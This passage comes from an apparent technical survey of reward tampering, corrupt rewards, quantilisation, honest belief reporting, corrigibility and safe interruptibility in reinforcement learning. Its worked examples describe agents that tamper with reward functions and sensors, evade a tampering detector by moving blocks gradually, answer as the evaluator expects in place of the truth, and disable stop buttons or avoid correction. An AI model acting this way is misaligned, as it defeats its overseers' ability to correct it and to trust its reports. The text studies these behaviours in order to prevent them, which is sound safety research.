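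In one test grid, the reward rises by one per step towards a goal worth 10. Two other corners show a reward of 11, but their true reward is 6. One of these corners has neighbours showing 7 and 6, so its reward differs from theirs by 4 and 5 over a distance of 1. The algorithm therefore flags the corner and lowers its reward to 6. A standard learner trained on the corrupt rewards earned 48 in true reward. With the algorithm it earned 64, as much as a learner that saw the true rewards, but it needed 1.8 times as many episodes.

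The method is guaranteed to behave optimally only if some optimal policy never enters a corrupt state, although it also worked in a second grid that broke this condition. The designer must also choose a distance that separates uncorrupted rewards from corrupt ones. That distance wouldn't help in the cleaning room, where the reading rises from 0 to 1 whether the robot vacuums up the dirt or covers it.

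Other guarantees assume a limit on how often corruption occurs, instead of on where it occurs. *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (2019) covers learners that face at most a given number of corrupted episodes. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2024) proves that, under its assumptions, a reward learned from partly corrupted human comparisons can be as accurate as one learned without the corruption. These results suit occasional errors, but a robot that has discovered that the shower corrupts its reward will return to it in every episode, so the number of corrupted episodes keeps growing.

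Missing rewards are easier to handle than false ones. In a monitored MDP, a monitor such as a human supervisor may hide the reward, but the agent's task stays the same when the supervisor is absent. Some of these problems are still unsolvable. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes an agent that can walk into a snake, collect gold bars, or take a path that leads to either a snake or a more valuable treasure. The agent can never find out which. No policy is best in both cases, and a cautious agent takes the gold. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) gives conditions under which an agent's estimate of the reward converges to the true reward. One condition is that every reward the agent sees is correct.

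### Choosing at random among the better options

If the agent can't find out which states are corrupt, it can still avoid relying on the single option it rates highest. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed quantilisation, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantiliser starts from a base distribution over actions, such as the probability that a person would take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top share $\alpha$ of the distribution, for example the top 10%.

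This restriction makes any action at most $1/\alpha$ times as likely as before, so if actions have hidden costs that are never negative, the expected cost is at most $1/\alpha$ times that of the base distribution. If a human trader would crash the market with one action in a million, a quantiliser that picks from the top 1% would do so at most once in 10,000, while an ordinary maximiser might do so every time. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same guarantee on costs has a higher expected utility.

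Everitt and colleagues apply the idea to corrupt rewards. Their agent visits every state, picks one at random from those that read at least $\delta$, and stays there. Suppose there are $N$ states, at most $q$ of them corrupt, and that the assumptions about free movement and many good states hold for all of them. At least $(1-\delta)N$ states then have a true reward of $\delta$ or more. In the worst case, all $q$ corrupt states read above the threshold and are really worth nothing. The chance of picking one of them is at most $q/((1-\delta)N)$, so the expected true reward per step is at least

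$$\delta\left(1-\frac{q}{(1-\delta)N}\right).$$

A higher threshold raises the reward of an honest state but leaves fewer honest states to choose from. The best compromise is $\delta=1-\sqrt{q/N}$. Since no policy can earn more than 1 per step, the regret per step is then at most

$$1-\left(1-\sqrt{q/N}\right)^2.$$

| Share of states that are corrupt | Best threshold $\delta$ | Limit on regret per step |
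|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| 4% | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.29 | 0.91 |

With two corrupt states among 1,000 risky ones, the ordinary learner and the CR agent can have a regret of 0.999 per step, while the quantiliser's is at most 0.09. Randomness helps because a predictable agent's worst case is corruption in exactly the state it prefers. Randomness would make no difference if the corrupt states were scattered at random.

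The agent has to choose randomly between sources of reward rather than between actions. Suppose one action leads to an honest state with a reward just under 1, and 99 actions lead to a single corrupt state with an observed reward of 1. An agent that usually takes the best-looking action and occasionally a random one will nearly always end up in the corrupt state. A quantiliser that picks randomly between the two states gets the honest one half the time.

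In most tasks, an agent can't collect a high reward by staying in one place. Everitt and colleagues give a general version that picks among policies that draw their rewards from separate sets of states. Its guarantee is weak when agents spend much of their time travelling between rewards, and it is impractical because the agent must first estimate the value of every policy that depends only on the current state.

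### Quantilisers in practice

Everitt and colleagues tested the simple idea on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, one to four goal tiles were worth 0.9, and empty tiles were worth 0.1. They compared quantilisers at three thresholds with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state. The table shows average rewards per step after a million steps, over 100 runs. For quantilisers, it uses the best of the three thresholds for each number of goals.

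| Goal tiles | Q-learning: observed | Q-learning: true | Best quantiliser: observed | Best quantiliser: true (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.009 | 0.84 | 0.38 ± 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.031 | 0.93 | 0.62 ± 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.009 | 0.92 | 0.77 ± 0.32 |

Q-learning settled on the corrupt tile. The quantiliser's results varied so much between runs because an agent that settles on one tile gets either 0.9 or nothing. The grid has too few good tiles for the regret limit to apply, but we can calculate the expected result directly. With four goals and one corrupt tile above the threshold, choosing evenly among the five gives $\tfrac45\times0.9=0.72$, close to the measured 0.77. With one goal, choosing evenly between it and the corrupt tile gives 0.45 at all three thresholds. The measured values were 0.38, 0.13 and 0.05, so the agent must have strongly favoured the corrupt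 tile at the two higher thresholds.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilisers that imitate the highest-scoring human demonstrations. The theoretical guarantee assumes that the proxy never understates the true reward, and overstates the value of the demonstrations by at most $k$ on average. A quantiliser that imitates the top fraction $\alpha$ of demonstrations then has a true reward of at least its proxy score minus $k/\alpha$. With $k=1$ and $\alpha=0.1$, its true reward could be up to 10 points below its proxy score, compared with at most 1 point for plain imitation. The quantiliser therefore has the better guarantee only if its proxy score is more than 9 points above the demonstrators' average.

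If the proxy can also understate the true reward without limit, a quantiliser no longer has the best guarantee. Large unmeasured benefits in some demonstrations could offset large harms in others on average, and the quantiliser might copy only the harmful ones. Taylor identified a similar weakness when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad consequences. In this situation, if the harms have a limit, either imitation or full optimisation has the better guarantee. If they don't, only imitation has any guarantee.

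Carey's three tasks were driving a car out of a valley, making a simulated one-legged robot hop, and playing video pinball without using a trick that traps the ball. In all three, quantilisers earned more true reward than agents trained to maximise the proxy. A quantiliser using the top 1% did much better than imitation at hopping, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation at the other two tasks. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball.

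Repeated choices weaken the protection. A quantiliser that picks from the top half at each of 20 steps can make a particular sequence of actions up to $2^{20}$ (about a million) times as likely as under the base distribution. Ranking whole plans and choosing once avoids this, but the agent then has to compare far more options. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists quantilisers as a complement to better human oversight. *MONA* (2025) notes that it is hard to decide what counts as good enough.

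### Corruption that the agent causes

The 2017 paper leaves open what happens if the agent can influence the corruption function. Suppose the cleaning robot can tape a photograph of a clean floor to its camera and carry it from room to room. To describe this as a CRMDP, the designer has to split each room into two states, one with the photograph and one without, and up to half of the states may then be corrupt. If half are, $2q$ equals the total number of states, so no majority vote can meet the theorem's condition, and the quantiliser's regret limit rises to 0.91. A safe state would still work if the lab's staff removed the photograph before evaluating anything. The theorems also assume that the agent always knows which state it is in, including whether the photograph is on its camera.

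*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) models an agent that can tamper with any feedback it gets from the user. In the paper's central case, the amount of corruption depends on the state the agent's action leads to, but not on which action the user is asked to judge. The paper uses this assumption to design a training method.

An agent might also change what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models this by letting a person's reward function change over time, partly in response to the agent, and shows that existing alignment techniques may encourage such influence. If the robot persuades its owner that hidden dirt doesn't matter, the owner will value the covered room at 1, matching the sensor's reward, although the owner's earlier preferences gave it 0. The robot's regret then depends on whether the owner's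 earlier or later preferences count, and no amount of feedback can determine which do.

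## Which reward designs remove the motive to tamper?

Everitt and colleagues (2021) doubt that isolating or encrypting the process that produces an agent's reward will keep it secure as agents become more capable. They study designs that leave the agent able to tamper but change how it scores its plans, so that tampering no longer helps. To check a design, they draw a diagram of what an action can affect and look for paths from the action to the score.

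### Reading motives from a diagram

A causal influence diagram has square nodes for the agent's decisions, round nodes for other variables and diamond-shaped nodes for utility. A solid arrow means one variable can directly affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision marks something the agent knows when it decides. The arrows never form a loop.

Suppose a cleaning robot makes a single decision, $A$. It affects how many patches of dirt the robot removes, $S$, and how many points its reward program gives per patch, $Z$. The reward $R$ is $S\times Z$. The diagram has four nodes and two routes from the decision to the reward:

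$$A\to S\to R\qquad\text{and}\qquad A\to Z\to R.$$

The owner wants the robot to earn reward only through the floor, $S$.

| Decision | Patches removed $S$ | Points per patch $Z$ | Reward | Reward if $Z$ stays at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the whole time | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Raise the points, then clean | 3 | 10 | 30 | 3 |

*Agent Incentives* tests for a motive to influence a variable $X$ by changing only the effect that the decision has through $X$. Let $U_{X_d}$ be the utility if $X$ took the value it would have had under some other decision $d$. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

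$$\mathbb E_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d}\mid o]\ne\mathbb E_{\pi^*}[U\mid o],$$

where $o$ is what the agent observes before it decides. The robot's best decision is to raise the points, which earns 30. If $Z$ had the value it has under plain cleaning, the same decision would earn 3, so the robot has an incentive to control $Z$.

In a diagram with one decision, this incentive is possible exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through $X$ to a utility node. If there is no such path, either the decision can't affect $X$ or $X$ can't affect utility, so replacing $X$'s value changes nothing. If there is such a path, some choice of numerical relationships between the variables creates the incentive.

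A diagram can therefore rule out a motive, but it can't show that the motive exists or how strong it is. If tampering raised the points only from 1 to 1.2, the robot would earn 3.6 by tampering, which is less than it would earn by cleaning the whole time. The formal incentive would remain, because the robot would gain from the higher points if it could get them without losing cleaning time. If the program ignored the robot's attempt to change it, there would be no incentive. The same diagram fits all three cases. The criterion also doesn't cover side effects that don't affect the reward, such as scratches on the floor.

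### Changing the reward function or its inputs

Everitt and colleagues distinguish two targets of tampering. The agent may change the reward function, for example by editing its code or by influencing the people who update it. It may also change the information that the function receives, as the robot does when it tapes a photograph to its camera. Let $\Theta_t$ be the reward function in use at step $t$, $C_t$ the condition of the camera and $O_t$ the observation. The unwanted paths are then

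$$A_1\to\Theta_2\to R_2\qquad\text{and}\qquad A_1\to C_2\to O_2\to R_2.$$

The running example is a small grid where a user wants the agent to push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. The initial reward function mistakenly rewards the agent for rocks. One tile holds the value of a rock and another the value of a diamond, and stepping on either tile switches its value between −1 and +1. If the agent visits the user, who stands on its direct route, both values become correct.

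| Agent | What it maximises | Best behaviour in the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The reward it receives | Sets both values to +1, then collects rocks and diamonds |
| Current-reward, anticipating changes | Its present reward function, expecting later functions to guide its later actions | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Current-reward, ignoring changes | Its present reward function, as if that function would guide all its later actions | Passes the user, then collects diamonds |
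| Direct learner | The user's intended reward, inferred from what the user tells it | Goes to the user at once, then collects diamonds |
| Counterfactual learner | The reward function the user would have chosen if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy | Collects diamonds |

### Scoring plans by the current reward function

In 2007, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an agent that can rewrite itself should judge simulated futures by its current reward function. At step $k$, it maximises the sum of $R(S_t;\Theta_k)$ over future steps $t$, whereas a standard agent maximises the sum of $R(S_t;\Theta_t)$. This removes the arrow from $\Theta_2$ to the reward. The cleaning robot would compare 4 and 3, the numbers in the last column of the first table, and clean the whole time.

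If the agent anticipates that a new reward function would change its later behaviour, another path remains:

$$A_1\to\Theta_2\to A_2\to S_3\to R_3.$$

The realistic agent's only remaining motive concerning its reward function is to preserve it. This motive helps protect the function from accidents, but it also leads the agent to avoid corrections.

The version that ignores changes to its reward function plans as if its present one would determine all its later actions. This removes the remaining path as well, so the agent has no motive to change its reward function or to protect it. However, the agent plans poorly. It may spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area, receive a correction it could have foreseen, and then have to push them out again.

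Both results assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions and that it scores only states of the world. If people can see the function, the agent may gain by changing it, as in the promise game with Alice. The version that anticipates changes also assumes that the reward function carries no information about how the world works. Otherwise, the agent might change the function to learn something from the user's reaction.

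Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, tested the idea in a variant of the grid where the agent can push a word that determines what counts as reward. At first diamonds count, but the grid has more rocks than diamonds. A standard learner soon learned to get more reward by pushing the word and collecting rocks. The current-reward agent didn't tamper, so it received less reward but did much better at collecting diamonds.

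The current-reward agent learned one value function for rocks in the goal area and another for diamonds, and maximised whichever one the word selected at the time. The designers had to tell it how to read the word. Because the reward was correct at the start, the experiment shows that the agent doesn't corrupt a good reward, but not that it accepts the correction of a bad one.

### Learning a reward that the agent can't influence

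A current-reward agent either resists corrections or fails to plan for them. The alternative is to treat the reward function as the output of a learning process and ensure that the agent's actions can't change the output the agent expects.

A direct learner maximises the user's intended reward, which its actions can't affect. The user's statements affect the agent's utility only by informing its later actions, so its only remaining motive for influencing them is to make them more informative about that reward.

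For example, suppose an agent thinks the user is equally likely to want rocks or diamonds. Collecting the right kind gives a reward of 10, collecting the wrong kind gives −10, and asking first reduces the reward by 1. Collecting either kind without asking has an expected value of 0, while asking first has a value of $10-1=9$. The agent will see this advantage only if it takes into account what it will learn while carrying out a plan. Everitt and colleagues warn programmers against the shortcut of scoring every plan by the agent's current estimate of the reward. With that shortcut, rocks and diamonds both score 0 whatever the user might answer, so a plan that begins by asking scores −1.

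A motive to gather information is usually welcome, but it could lead an agent to interrogate its user by force. The main practical difficulty is that designers must specify how the user's statements depend on the intended reward, including statements that the agent has manipulated. The agent can't learn this relationship from experience because it never observes the intended reward. If the designers get it wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative.

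A counterfactual learner works out which reward function the user would have installed if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy, such as walking to the user and waiting. Its real actions can't change what would have happened under that policy, so they can't affect its reward by changing the reward function. It may still have an incentive to seek information about what would have happened. It can learn from experience how users revise reward functions, so designers don't have to specify this in advance.

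However, the agent may ignore real corrections. Suppose the owner finds vacuuming at night too loud and changes the robot's reward. The robot would never have vacuumed under the safe policy, so the owner would never have made this change, and the robot disregards it. Both kinds of learner can also require a lot of computation. Everitt and colleagues suggest adding a safeguard from the current-reward design, which is to have the agent plan as if its learning process would never change. The agent then has no reason to stop the user from replacing that process.

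### Rewarding beliefs instead of observations

None of these designs protects the reward function's inputs. In another version of the grid, the agent and the reward function share a camera that shows only four tiles, and the agent can cover the view of each tile with a picture of a diamond. A standard agent covers all four and walks to the goal area. This also hides information the agent might need. With separate cameras, the agent could falsify the reward function's input and still see clearly, so its motive to tamper would be stronger.

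In theory, a reward function that depends on the agent's entire history can remove the motive to tamper by rewarding only one exact sequence of behaviour that completes the task. But a designer who knew that sequence could program it directly.

Hibbard's proposal to take utility from the agent's model of the world is more practical. The agent keeps a belief state, a summary of everything it has done and seen, and the reward function scores this summary instead of the latest observation. An agent that remembers covering its view with a picture of a diamond doesn't come to believe that there is a real diamond behind the picture. Training can encourage accurate beliefs, because the agent can remove the picture and must then predict what it will see.

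This design removes the arrow from observations to reward, but observations still affect the reward through the agent's beliefs. The path criterion therefore doesn't rule out a motive to tamper with the camera. The argument that the agent has no such motive assumes that its beliefs account for the tampering and that the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly. If the function misinterprets some belief states, the agent has a motive to enter them.

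The design also creates a new target for tampering, the model that turns observations into beliefs. Suppose the model represents 90% confidence in a clean floor as (0.9, 0.1), and an update changes that representation to (0.1, 0.9). An unchanged reward function would then reward the opposite behaviour. An agent that anticipates this may try to prevent updates to its model. An agent that ignores future changes to its model has no such motive, as long as the reward function stays fixed and the agent's model and beliefs affect the world only through its actions.

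Everitt and colleagues combine belief-based reward with an agent that plans using its current reward function and ignores future changes to it. Under their assumptions, neither kind of tampering helps this agent get reward. The reward function may still describe the task badly.

### Approving one action while taking another

Decoupled approval changes the training data instead of the agent's planning. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, a supervisor scores how good an action would be in the current state, including its long-term consequences, so the agent can maximise approval one step at a time. At each step, the algorithm independently draws two actions from the agent's policy. The agent carries out one, $a$, and the supervisor scores the other, $k$.

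Suppose the agent cleans or tampers with equal probability. The supervisor gives cleaning a score of 1 and tampering a score of 0, but whenever the agent actually tampers, any score it receives rises by 10.

| Action being scored | True approval | Average observed score if the agent takes the same action | Average observed score with decoupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | (1 + 11)/2 = 6 |
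| Tamper | 0 | 10 | (0 + 10)/2 = 5 |

With decoupling, tampering inflates the scores of both actions equally, so cleaning keeps its true lead of 1.

In the general proof, the observed score is the true approval $\delta(s,k)$ plus an error $c_{s'}$ that depends only on the state $s'$ that the agent's action leads to. A policy-gradient algorithm, which adjusts action probabilities directly, changes the policy on average in proportion to

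$$\mathbb E\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]+\mathbb E[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb E\big[\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big].$$

The error has a separate factor because the algorithm draws $a$ and $k$ independently. The last expectation is always zero because the action probabilities add up to 1, so the average update is the same as it would be without tampering. For a Q-learning version, the paper proves that in small environments the learned differences between actions converge to the true differences in approval.

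The tests used a simulated 3D world in which an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks stores the agent's feedback, and the agent can corrupt it by moving the blocks. An episode counts as tampering if the observed and true feedback ever differ by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
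| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Q-learning, approval of the action taken | 26% | 9.5 |
| Q-learning, decoupled approval | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy gradient, approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Policy gradient, decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward, which the agent could not corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

The detector had caught every case of tampering by a separately trained agent, but the agent trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time and escaped detection in 46% of episodes.

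One-step approval alone, without decoupling, produced most of the improvement over standard training. An agent trained this way had no reason to seek out the blocks but used them when it came across them on its way to the apples. Decoupling reduced this opportunistic tampering. The 6% tampering rate that remained under policy gradients matches the rate of an agent that gained nothing from tampering, so much of it may be accidental.

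Each result averages only two training runs. The approval scores came from a network trained on the true reward, and human supervisors might struggle to judge actions the agent never takes. The proof's assumption also fails if an action raises only its own score, as when a message persuades the supervisor to approve of sending that same message. The paper acknowledges that the assumption is too strong for many real settings and does not strictly hold even in its simulated world.

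### Ignoring effects that pass through a delicate variable

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalise several of these remedies. They call part of the world delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. A person's political beliefs are an example. The designer chooses a default action $\bar a$ and scores any other action $a$ by the return

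$$U(a,\,Z_{\bar a}),$$

where the delicate variables $Z$ behave as they would have done after the default action and everything else responds to $a$. In the diagram that describes this objective, no path leads from the agent's action to $Z$, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on $Z$.

If plain cleaning is the robot's default action, this rule gives the last column of the first table. A current-reward agent keeps the reward function at its present value, while a counterfactual learner uses the value that would have resulted from a safe policy. Decoupled approval also fits the pattern, and its default is a second action drawn from the agent's own policy.

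In a small test, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path gives 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push the person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and gets 10. A path-specific agent, which treats the person's position as delicate, takes the long path because the short one is useless if the person hasn't moved. If the person has already ended up in the river for another reason, it takes the short path. On a separate score that subtracts 11 for pushing someone, the ordinary agent gets −1 and the path-specific agent gets 1.

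The agent gains nothing by moving the person, but it also isn't trying to keep the person safe or to leave the world unchanged. The method is therefore safe only if the delicate variable is also stable, meaning that actions not chosen to change it rarely do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives clumsy handling.

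The second test examines a case without stability. A simulated recommender system earns a reward whenever a user clicks on an article, and users become more interested in the topics it shows them. Treating users' preferences as delicate reduced the drift in their tastes, with little loss of accuracy. It did not eliminate the drift, some of which occurred even when the system chose articles at random.

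The method is also hard to apply outside a simulator. To score tampering, designers need to know how the floor would look if the robot tampered and what the points would be if it only cleaned, and no single real run shows both. Farquhar and colleagues note that beyond one-step effects, experiments alone can't identify these quantities, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions. Designers also have to decide which parts of the world count as delicate, which is partly an ethical choice.

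### Wrong diagrams and wrong objectives

Leaving an arrow out of a diagram assumes that one thing does not influence another. If that assumption is wrong, the analysis can miss the path that a capable agent would use, whereas an extra arrow only makes the analysis more cautious. *Agent Incentives* suggests that designers often know the relevant causes because they built the system. This is more convincing when the agent might alter a reward file than when it might influence the beliefs of a person who talks to it every day. Causal relationships that change over time are also hard to represent in a diagram.

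Even when a diagram describes the objective correctly, the training algorithm may optimise something else. In the Q-learning version of decoupled approval, for example, the algorithm has to correct for updating its estimates for some actions more often than for others. Without this correction, the same approval scores can lead it to converge on a policy that tampers. In the apple test, removing the correction raised tampering from 12% to 19% of episodes. The paper therefore analyses the learning process instead of assuming a utility function. Its proofs still don't cover how a neural network generalises to new situations, so Turner's objection that a trained network need not pursue its reward applies here too.

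### Can training make an agent report its beliefs?

Belief-based reward requires knowing what the agent believes. The obvious way to find out is to ask the agent and reward correct answers. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses causal influence diagrams to study whether such training produces honest agents. An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it gives the value the agent considers most probable. The two coincide for a sufficiently capable agent whose observations determine the answer, so rewarding true answers seems a reasonable way to train for honesty.

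Judging the answers is difficult because the evaluator doesn't always know the truth. Suppose the evaluator asks whether the floor is clean and checks the answer against a camera image. If no training home has dirt hidden under a rug, the evaluator is always right during training. An honest agent that reports the state of the floor then gets a perfect score, but so does an "evaluation simulator" that reports what the evaluator will conclude. In a home where a rug covers dirt, the honest agent answers "dirty" and the simulator answers "clean".

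The main theorem generalises this example. It assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, and that the training method does not distinguish between agents that answer optimally in training. The method may then produce the evaluation simulator. The proof compares the goal of giving the answer most likely to be true with that of matching the evaluator. Both goals have the same optimal policies in training, so training could produce an agent that pursues the second everywhere.

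If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can predict, every optimal agent is dishonest, because matching those mistakes scores higher than reporting its own best guess. The theorem also assumes, among other technical conditions, that the agent's answer affects only its score.

Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables, that each question clearly refers to one of them, and that the agent is right about what it directly observes. Dropping these assumptions is unlikely to help, because they mostly make honesty easier to define. The assumption of indifference matters much more. It means that, as far as the developers know, training could produce either agent. The theorem therefore rules out certainty but doesn't estimate how often training would produce a simulator. It also doesn't apply to a method known to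 favour honest agents, or to one that gives feedback on an agent's internal workings as well as its answers.

Reading beliefs directly from a neural network might avoid the problem, but someone has to train or check the tool that reads them. If the evaluator can see the truth in every test case, a tool that finds the agent's belief about the floor will give the same readings as one that finds its prediction of the evaluator's verdict.

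## Can incentives make an agent accept interruption and correction?

An agent with no motive to tamper with its reward may still have a motive to stop people from switching it off. Suppose the cleaning robot expects a return of 10 if it carries on and 0 if its owner presses the stop button, which will happen with probability 0.3. Its expected return is then 7 if it leaves the button alone and $10 - c$ if it disables the button, where $c$ is the amount by which disabling it reduces the return. The robot therefore disables the button whenever $c$ is below 3. The same reasoning leads a realistic agent to protect its goals.

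Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, list what a utility function would have to do to solve this problem:

- It makes the agent shut down when someone presses the button.
- It gives the agent no incentive to prevent the press.
- It gives the agent no incentive to press the button itself or cause others to press it.
- It gives the agent an incentive to build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
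- Otherwise, it leaves the agent pursuing its normal goal.

Rewarding the robot for shutting down doesn't easily meet these conditions. If the reward for shutdown were 12, leaving the button alone would be worth 10.6, and the robot would gain by pressing the button itself if doing so reduced its reward by less than 1.4. A robot that couldn't reach the button might do something alarming to make its owner press it. A shutdown reward of exactly 10 removes the incentives to cause and to resist shutdown, but only until the robot's prospects change. If it then found a way to get a reward of 50, it would resist shutdown again.

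*Shutdown seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) argues for making shutdown the agent's goal, so that an agent that escaped human control would switch itself off instead of harming anyone. Such an agent has an incentive to manipulate people, as Soares and colleagues warn, but Goldstein and Robinson argue that this problem is not so serious.

### Compensating the agent for a shutdown

Indifference methods recalculate the payoff as the agent's prospects change. In Soares and colleagues' version, the agent takes an action $a$, sees whether anyone has pressed the button, and then acts again. Let $U_N$ be its normal utility and $U_S$ a utility that rewards shutting down. The agent maximises $U_N$ if nobody presses the button and $U_S+f(a)$ if somebody does, where

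$$f(a)=\mathbb E[U_N\mid\text{no press};a]-\mathbb E[U_S\mid\text{press};a].$$

The first term compensates the agent for what it would have earned, and the second cancels what it expects from shutting down. In the opening example, $f$ is $10-0=10$, so the robot gets 10 with or without a press, and disabling the button only reduces its total by $c$. Once the owner has pressed the button, the robot can no longer affect $f$, so it does what $U_S$ rewards and shuts down.

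The compensation also removes any motive to keep the button working. Suppose the robot is building a helper machine, and giving the helper a stop function would reduce the robot's normal return by 0.1. $U_S$ is 0 if both machines stop and −100 if the helper keeps running.

| Helper machine | Utility without a press | $U_S$ after a press | Compensation | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
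| With a stop function | 9.9 | 0 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Without one | 10 | −100 | 110 | 10 |

The robot leaves out the stop function, and Soares and colleagues prove that it would do so no matter how little this saves or how bad the result is according to $U_S$.

Their other objection is that the agent can gain by having the button pressed after bad news. Suppose the agent's normal utility is 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches the toss, its expected utility is 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button after tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected utility given no press is 10, and the agent gets the same amount in compensation after tails. Building the arm therefore raises its expected utility to 10, although the arm doesn't affect the coin.

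Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, calculate the compensation from the history that has actually occurred. When the agent switches from reward $R$ to reward $R'$ after history $h$, it receives

$$C=V^*_R(h)-V_{R'}(h),$$

the most it could still expect from the old reward minus what it expects from the new one. After tails, the old reward is worth 0, so the arm gains nothing. They prove that the agent acts optimally for $R$ before the switch and for $R'$ after it.

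In their example, a robot at a concert gives wristbands to guests who are old enough to drink, and later serves drinks to people who wear one. Humans check 1% of guests, and the robot loses 1 point if a check finds a mistake with a wristband. It earns 1 point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. Half the guests are adults, and a guest's appearance correctly indicates their age two thirds of the time.

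| Policy at the door | Points per guest without compensation | Points per guest with compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Wristbands for guests who look adult | 0.497 | −0.003 |
| Wristbands for everyone | 0.990 | −0.005 |

Without compensation, the robot gives everyone a wristband so that it can sell more drinks. Compensation between the two jobs stops drink sales from affecting its choice at the door.

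This agent still won't give up any $R$ to keep the switching mechanism working, since it cares only about $R$ until the switch. It would also lose nothing by deleting the compensation. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest cancelling slightly less than the full value of the new reward, which should make the correction more stable.

### Learning from interrupted experience

An agent that learns by trial and error may learn to avoid interruptions without planning to, because it earns less reward where they happen. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) treats an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy. When an operator presses the button at step $t$, the system forces the agent to follow an interruption policy with probability $\theta_t$. A learner is safely interruptible if, for any rule about when to interrupt and any interruption policy, $\theta_t$ can rise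 towards 1 while the agent's own policy still becomes optimal for a future without interruptions.

Their main example, in household terms, is a robot with a discount factor of 0.5. It can dust the hall for a reward of 0.9 per step or do a kitchen job for 1 per step. Without interruptions, the hall is worth 1.8 and the kitchen job 2. But in the kitchen, the owner makes the robot stand still half the time, and it gets a reward of 0 for each step it stands still.

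Q-learning and a similar algorithm, Sarsa, both estimate an action's value as its reward plus the discounted value of the next action. Q-learning uses the best next action and Sarsa uses the one the robot actually takes:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r+\gamma\,Q(s',a_{\text{next}}).$$

Suppose both start with correct values for a world without interruptions. Working in the kitchen is then worth 2, and standing still for one step is worth $0+0.5\times2=1$. Their new estimates for going to the kitchen are:

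| Algorithm | Owner doesn't intervene | Owner intervenes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 | 2 |
| Sarsa | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 | 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 | 1.75 |

Sarsa's average is below the hall's 1.8, so it learns to stay where nobody interrupts it. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by updating Sarsa with a next action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced action. Armstrong and O'Rourke show that this is equivalent to adding a compensating reward, which is always zero for Q-learning.

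In a finite MDP where the agent can get from any state to any other, Q-learning finds the correct values as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Interruptions that always succeeded could prevent this, so $\theta_t$, the probability that an interruption succeeds, has to start below 1.

AIXI is a poor candidate for the same guarantee because it may stop exploring. Orseau and Armstrong instead use an agent that goes through a list of deterministic worlds, picks the first one that fits its history, follows the best policy for that world, and occasionally acts at random for a while. If relying on a wrong world would keep reducing the agent's reward by a noticeable amount, some finite sequence of actions can show that the world is wrong, and the agent will eventually complete that sequence without interruption during one of its random periods. Its average shortfall in reward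 therefore tends to zero in every deterministic computable world.

The proof uses $\theta_t=1-1/\log(t+1)$. With natural logarithms, the system ignores about 14% of button presses at step 1,000 and still ignores about 7% at step one million, which is too many for an emergency stop. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether $\theta_t$ can rise faster. They also assume that the reward is correct, so the guarantee doesn't cover an agent that people interrupt because its reward is wrong.

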